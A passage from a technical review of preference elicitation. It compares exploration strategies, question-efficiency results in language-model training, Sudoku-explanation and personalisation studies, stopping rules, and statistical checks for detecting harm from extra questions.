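| Best recommendation set | A full belief | Best or nearly best next question, looking one step ahead | From a fraction of a second with shortcuts to weeks for an exact search |
| Posterior sampling | A full belief | Low average regret over many rounds, if the model is right | One draw and one search per option, plus updating the belief |
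| Dueling bandits | Estimated chances of winning and their uncertainty | Low total regret over many rounds | Usually small, but learning takes many rounds |
| Counting contradictions | A sample of possible weights | Results on the chance of finding the best option as questions accumulate | Fast enough for real-time use with a list of options |
| MACHOP | One set of weights and two counts per feature | None proved | 1.4 to 3.0 seconds in the user study |

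The guarantees in the table mostly describe long runs or a single step, so none of them shows what happens between 30 and 50 questions. They also assume the model is correctly specified, and may not hold if it isn't.

Another approach plans a batch of questions together. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system first collects pairs of behaviours without asking about them, then uses a D-optimal design to pick the comparisons that reduce its uncertainty about all the weights together. If there are two features and each question varies one of them, the design's score is the product of the number of questions about each. Ten questions about the first feature score 10 × 0 = 0, while five about each score 5 × 5 = 25, so the design would never spend a whole session on two options that lack the same feature. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the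 number of rounds, and people can answer the questions within a batch in any order. But an answer can't influence the choice of other questions in its batch.

### Measured savings in language-model training

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent evidence that exploration saves questions. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen responses, and the system chose two to compare. Its reward model had 100 small extra networks that each predicted which response would be preferred, and the system picked the pair on which their predictions varied most.

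Disagreement between networks is different from an uncertain answer. If three networks all predict that response X has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the variance is zero and there is little to learn from asking. If they predict 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the average is the same but the variance is 0.11, and the answer will show which network was closer. In one of the paper's examples, where the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment, the networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

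With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system did as well as a standard one that used 200,000, all collected from the starting language model. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times, compared with this tenfold reduction. The system also updated both models continually, so exploration may not account for the whole reduction. Asghari and colleagues expect it to reach a thousandfold with a million comparisons, but that estimate extrapolates the standard system's curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used.

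They also found that earlier methods that kept updating the language model improved for a while and then, in their words, "tank". Lowering the learning rate delayed the fall, and going back to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than their own fix, which was to add a small positive constant to the signal that sets how strongly the language model favours each response. This stopped the collapse even in the version that picked its two responses at random. In this case, a better update rule solved the problem without changing how the system chose its questions, which is a reason not to assume that exploration would have fixed the Sudoku result.

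All of these savings were measured with simulated feedback, and simulated judges answer difficult comparisons as readily as easy ones. Asghari and colleagues replaced people with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also reports faster learning and more accurate predictions with few queries, but it too used a stand-in for human judges, and it mainly tested the reward model's accuracy.

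### When to explore

The Choice Perceptron explores early and exploits late, and experiments by Sun and colleagues also supported this order. To check that variety itself made the difference, they trained the model Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in the fixed set. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of data added to Zephyr's win rate.

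| Training round | Varied fixed set | Better but less varied responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Second, after a first round on the fixed set | 3.0 | 8.6 |

Neither kind of data came from Zephyr itself, so the reversal can't be due to the model learning from its own outputs. Some of the reversal may occur because the model learns less from a second round of the same kind of data.

They also propose a test for when to switch. A preference model compares the language model's own responses with those in the fixed set. If the language model's responses win more than half the time, it should learn from them, and otherwise from the fixed set. Llama-3 won 62 per cent of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr 40 per cent and Phi-2 23 per cent. Across these three models and the versions of them after one round of training, the test picked the more useful data in eight of nine cases.

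A similar test would have given a different schedule in the Sudoku study. Leaving out steps where people had no preference, the Choice Perceptron's explanations beat the smallest ones 20 per cent of the time after 10 answers, 57 per cent after 30 and 48 per cent after 50. The method was already mostly exploiting by round 10. By that test, it started exploiting well before it was good enough and should have gone back to exploring by the end. On the same schedule, MACHOP won only 33 per cent of the time after 10 answers but recovered. The comparison is only suggestive, because the smallest explanations are a baseline and not a varied set to learn from.

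A study of film recommendations seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, simulated 300 users and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, choose between two lists of films for each. One list came entirely from the groups of films the user watched most, and the other came mostly from different groups.

| Films in the user's history | Exploratory list preferred, 5 films | Exploratory list preferred, 10 films |
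|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 60.8% |

With 300 users, 48.3 per cent is indistinguishable from an even split, but the preference for exploration when histories are long is clear. If that pattern carried over to elicitation, a system should explore more as it learns more.

Bianchi's result on exploration probably doesn't carry over, because the word means something different here. Bianchi measured whether a judge liked an unfamiliar selection. The system didn't learn from the judge's choice, so the result doesn't measure how useful exploration is as a source of information. Someone who has watched fifty similar films may want a change even if the system knows their taste perfectly, but a person learning to solve a Sudoku has no obvious reason to want a more unusual explanation after the fiftieth question.

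The study is also weak evidence about recommendations. Both lists drew films at random from the chosen groups, and at most 3 per cent of the lists contained any film the user was known to have rated highly. With a standard recommender, 65 to 80 per cent of users got a list containing such a film. The judge was therefore choosing between two lists that probably didn't suit the user well, and Bianchi notes that no real users have confirmed the judge's preferences.

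The better rule is to base exploration on the remaining uncertainty about the user's preferences. That usually means exploring early, but a new kind of puzzle, a run of surprising answers or a neglected feature can make exploration worthwhile again in round 40. A schedule that depends only on the round number can't adjust for these.

### What exploration costs

Exploring can mean showing people worse options. In the laptop example, a customer who sees D and E can choose only something worth 5, and may leave before the shop shows them A or C. The Choice Perceptron and MACHOP limit this problem by always including the current favourite, so that exploration affects only the second option. Perturbed rankings limit it by making only small changes to what people would see anyway.

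Exploration is harder on users when they have to live with an option before they can judge it. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, consider a system that asks users how much they would have to save on electricity to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. People can answer this more easily and accurately if they have recently felt the difference. The system may therefore have to make the house uncomfortable before it can ask a good question, so exploration and exploitation do conflict here.

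Exploration can still be worthwhile. Suppose only one of ten thermostat settings suits someone. That setting is worth 10 a day, the others are worth 0, and the person can identify the right one only after a day of trials, which has a value of −5. Over 30 days, picking settings at random yields 30 on average, while running the trials first yields 285. Perrault and Boutilier prove that the best policy that asks no questions can be arbitrarily worse than one that both asks questions and controls the system.

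Sudoku explanations mostly avoid this problem, since people can read both before they answer. But exploratory pairs may take more effort, because two explanations that use different rules are harder to compare than two that differ by a single digit. Foschini and colleagues report only how long the program took to produce each pair. By the fiftieth question, MACHOP needed 3.0 seconds and the Choice Perceptron 1.3, which adds up to a difference of little more than a minute over the whole session. With simulated users, whose preferences led to harder searches, MACHOP took 36 seconds per Sudoku question. Fixing the order of the cells in advance cut this to 13 seconds but raised average regret from 0.4 to 0.6.

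Asking a different kind of question may save people more effort than choosing better pairs. In the *LILO* (2025) experiments, one statement in ordinary language could help the search more than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, especially at the start. Someone who says "I find block rules easier than row rules" tells the system directly about a trade-off that it might otherwise need many questions to find. *LILO* also notes that the effort is hard to compare, because it depends on the questions asked and, for pairwise comparisons, on how complex the person's utility function is and what kind of options they see.

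## How many questions to ask, and how to notice harm

In recent systems, more questions usually help, although the first few bring most of the gain. The longest curves of performance against number of questions come from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). Its system, UserAlign, generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images in reply to a request, asks the user to compare pairs from the pool, and returns one of them. Like the Sudoku program, it learns a linear utility function, but its features are 64 or 512 numbers that a pretrained model assigns to each response.

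They also tested a simpler method, which asks about random pairs and then fits the weights to all the answers. The table shows the percentage of times its choice beat a standard response. The users were language models role-playing people described to them.

| Questions | Food | Travel | Images | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
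| 10 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 68.0 | 77.9 |
| 20 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| 50 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| 199 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 84.7 | 84.5 |

The curves flatten but show no clear late decline. The two small falls, for travel and images, are well within the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. Textbook overfitting should be worst when 64 weights are fitted to only five answers, but the choices had already improved a lot by that point. This method has two protections that the Choice Perceptron lacks, random questions and refitting, but the results don't show which matters more.

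Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people on Mechanical Turk. Half played the role of a person described to them, and the rest relied on their own preferences. At the end, each participant compared the system's earlier and later choices with the standard response, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Task | Questions | UserAlign: wins (%) | Random pairs: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
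| Food, playing a described person | 5, then 10 | 82.5, then 89.2 | 71.7, then 78.3 |
| Food, own taste | 5, then 10 | 79.2, then 85.8 | 73.3, then 76.7 |
| Images, playing a described person | 10, then 20 | 81.7, then 90.0 | 75.6, then 81.5 |
| Images, own taste | 10, then 20 | 79.8, then 82.4 | 78.3, then 79.2 |

All eight results improved with more questions, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody answered more than 20 questions, and the Sudoku decline came after 30.

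Some systems need very few questions because they have learned which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for new users that learns these patterns from other people's complete preference profiles. If someone dislikes a conversational tone, for example, the system raises its estimate that they want formal definitions. A typical user cares about only two to four of the 15 criteria on the system's list. The system asks 5 questions and predicts the user's remaining preferences.

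They tested it on simulated users. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Type of problem | No questions, average preferences assumed | Five questions, reinforcement learning | Five questions, Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
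| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

The Bayesian method averages 80.8, but assuming that the user has average preferences gives 75.5 without asking any questions. Five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones, so most of the benefit came from what the system inferred from each answer rather than from which questions it asked. Bose and colleagues did not test users who answer inconsistently or change their minds.

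### Harm without a late decline

On three of the four types of problem, the language model trained by reinforcement learning did worse with five questions than the simple average did with none. Its training signal was a single score for the final response, which didn't show which questions had been useful. On the mathematics problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

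*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) found similar harm in tests of 21 language models on ten sets of problems. Each model could ask a simulated user up to five questions before responding. The users answered briefly and volunteered nothing, and another language model judged how well each response suited them. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29.0 per cent), the model's personalised responses suited users less well than those it gave without trying to personalise.

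Asking more questions correlated with better alignment (r = 0.445). Li and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the models asking too few questions, only about 1.4 on average. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model that asks more may also be better at using the answers. When the researchers forced models to ask 2, 4 or 8 questions, asking more improved alignment on social problems but worsened it on mathematics and science.

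Harm from poor questioning is different from a late decline, as two invented curves show:

| Alignment score after | 0 questions | 2 questions | 4 questions | 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor questioning | 60 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Late decline | 60 | 65 | 75 | 68 |

The first system never gets back to its starting score, but each answer from the second question onwards helps, so stopping at 2 questions instead of 8 would make it worse. The second system is always better than it was at the start, but its last four questions made it worse. The 29.0 per cent figure compares asking with not asking, so it can't show whether any model improved and then got worse.

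The Sudoku study contains both patterns. After 10 answers, the Choice Perceptron did worse than choosing the smallest explanations, which requires no questions. The late decline occurred separately, between 30 and 50 answers.

In *PrefDisco*, two-thirds of the loss in accuracy occurred without any questions. The models solved 65.2 per cent of the problems without personalising, 61.8 per cent when they received the user's full preferences in advance, and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask for them. This loss concerns correct answers, not alignment, but it suggests that the models also had trouble using preferences they had been given.

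### When to stop

A system can decide for itself when to stop asking questions. Boutilier considers a question worth asking if its expected value of information outweighs the burden of asking it. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, also suggest stopping when this value is small enough. Users may also lose patience. In the paper's simulations, users had a 10 per cent chance of quitting at each question, so only 35 per cent would answer all ten questions.

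UserAlign instead bases its stopping rule on worst-case regret. It keeps every set of weights that is still plausible given the user's answers, and finds the option that could beat the current top choice by the most under any of them. If that margin is small, the system stops asking questions. Otherwise, it asks the user to compare the two options.

An assistant that can give a short or a long answer illustrates both rules. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to the user being in a hurry and 20 per cent to the user being a student. The short answer is worth 10 to someone in a hurry and 4 to a student, and the long answer is worth 6 and 9 respectively. The assistant can ask which the user prefers, but each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of the answer, and it assumes that 10 per cent of replies are wrong. Under the second rule, it ignores any type of user with a probability below 1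 per cent and stops asking when worst-case regret is 1 or less.

| Replies so far | Chance the user is in a hurry | Best choice | Expected gain from one more reply | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Short | 0.58 | 5 |
| "Short" | 97.3% | Short | 0 | 5 |
| "Short" twice | 99.7% | Short | 0 | 0 |
| "Long" | 30.8% | Long | 0.76 | 4 |

Under both rules, the assistant starts by asking a question. If the reply is "short", it stops under the first rule, because a "long" reply to the next question would only return its estimate to 80 per cent and wouldn't change its choice. Under the second rule, it asks once more, because the user could still be a student. If the first reply is "long", it keeps asking under both rules.

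As Boutilier points out, the first rule can stop too early because it looks only one question ahead. That does no harm here, because although two more questions could change the choice, their expected gain is only 0.07, less than the penalty for asking one.

### When the model is wrong about itself

Both rules depend on the assistant's probability estimates. If the assistant underestimates how often people answer wrongly, it becomes confident too soon. A distracted student who answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of saying "short" twice. The assistant then puts the probability that the user is a student at 0.3 per cent and stops asking under either rule. With the correct error rate, that probability would be 10 per cent, and the assistant would keep asking under the second rule.

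The assistant can also be wrong when every reply is honest. A user might value a worked example at 9, the short answer at 5 and the long one at 3, while the assistant believes that worked examples are worth 3 to every user. The user says "short" each time, the assistant grows more confident, and both rules stop with a true regret of 4. Lower thresholds would only lead to more questions about the same two options.

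The first rule is particularly weak at detecting a late decline, because if a system updates its beliefs correctly, the expected effect of another answer on its choices is never negative. The rule can therefore identify when further questions seem useless, but not when they have become harmful. The Choice Perceptron can't apply either rule as it stands, because it doesn't track its uncertainty.

A stopping rule that allows for mistaken answers can require many more questions. Pădurean and colleagues prove that one version of UserAlign, which allows for random errors, has a high probability of returning a nearly best response when it stops. But in the simulations with language-model users, it reached the limit of 199 questions in every run with a regret threshold of 0.5 or lower. With a threshold of 0.5, the practical version, which treats every answer as correct, stopped after about 11 questions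 on food and 34 on images.

This assumption causes trouble when someone contradicts themselves. If no weights fit all the answers, the practical version keeps only its single best estimate. Under that estimate, no option beats the current favourite, so the worst-case regret is zero and the system stops, even though the contradiction has shown that the assumption is false. A mistake that doesn't produce a contradiction can be worse, because it rules out the true weights without any warning. The study with real people used fixed numbers of questions, so it didn't test how well the stopping rule works.

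A more flexible model helps only partly. Martin and colleagues argue that the usual assumptions, such as linear utility, may be too restrictive for real preferences, so they train neural networks on past sessions to predict answers and the value of the final recommendation. But they warn that a system trained against a learned model of users can overfit to that model if it differs from real users. They suggest that combining several models may help.

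### Checks that don't rely on the model

A more independent check is to ask about some randomly chosen pairs and keep the answers out of training. If the model's fit to its training answers improves while its accuracy on these pairs falls, it is overfitting. The pairs have to be random because questions selected using the model may all come from the narrow range where it works well. Dragone and colleagues used a similar check, cross-validation, to set the step size, but they held back answers to questions that their system had selected.

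A learned model can be accurate on random pairs and still make a bad final choice, so it helps to test its choices too. For example, a program can save its weights every ten questions, then show the user what an earlier version and the latest version would choose. It should hide which is which and randomize their positions. If the user prefers the earlier version's choices, the program can go back to that version's weights.

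Repeated questions, suggested earlier as a way to detect careless answers, can also test the error rate that a stopping rule assumes. If that rate is 10 per cent, 82 per cent of repeated replies should match. If only 60 per cent match, the true rate is about 28 per cent, and the rule will stop too soon. But consistency doesn't prove that the answers are good, because a tired person might always pick the shorter explanation.

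There is little evidence for these checks in elicitation. The UserAlign study with real people comes closest to testing saved versions, because participants judged an earlier and a later choice without knowing their source. But it compared each with a standard response and didn't use the result to decide which version to keep. Neither UserAlign nor the study by Bose and colleagues measured consistency, because UserAlign avoided repeating pairs and Bose and colleagues ask about each criterion at most once. Neither study reports keeping a user's answers to random pairs out of training. In language-model training, Asghari and colleagues avoided a collapse by going back to an earlier version, although changing the update rule worked better.

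### What the checks cost one user

The Choice Perceptron's share in the Sudoku study fell from 45 to 39 per cent. Detecting a difference of this size for a single user takes a lot of answers if each version is compared separately with the smallest explanation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of held-out answers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

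That makes about 2,120 answers for the two versions. At the Sudoku study's pace of 7 to 14 seconds per pair, one person would need four to eight hours. Pădurean and colleagues paid $1.80 for sessions that averaged 7.5 minutes, and at that rate the test would cost $60 to $120 per user. An ordinary user would not agree to this just to get better Sudoku explanations.

Comparing the versions on the same questions takes far fewer answers. Both versions predict the answer to every random pair, so each answer tests both, and only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If only the earlier version is right on 13 per cent of pairs and only the later one on 7 per cent, they disagree on 20 per cent and the difference is again 6 points. Detecting it takes about 430 answers.

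Comparing the versions' choices directly can require even fewer answers, because the program can first find the puzzle steps where they choose different explanations, then ask only about those. If the user prefers the earlier version's explanation on 65 per cent of those steps, 85 answers are enough.

| Test | Answers needed | Time for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Each version against the smallest explanation | 2,120 | 4 to 8 hours |
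| Both versions on the same random pairs | 430 | 50 to 100 minutes |
| One version against the other, only where they differ | 85 | 10 to 20 minutes |
| The same, to pick a version without proving it is better | 20 | 2 to 5 minutes |

The last row is the most practical. Choosing which version to keep doesn't require statistical significance, because the program has to use one of them anyway. With 20 answers and a true preference of 65 per cent, the better version wins a majority 88 per cent of the time, ties 7 per cent and loses 5 per cent. If the preference is closer to even, the program will pick the wrong version more often, but the mistake will usually matter less.

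Asking 20 extra questions would still make a 50-question session 40 per cent longer, and could tire the user. Once the program has made its choice, it can also learn from these answers, but it then needs new ones for the next check.

Testing many saved versions brings back the problem of overrated winners. If five versions are equally good and each gets 20 answers against the same alternative, the top scorer will appear to win about 63 per cent of its comparisons when its true rate is 50. It is safer to compare the latest version with one earlier version chosen in advance, or to retest the apparent winner on fresh answers.
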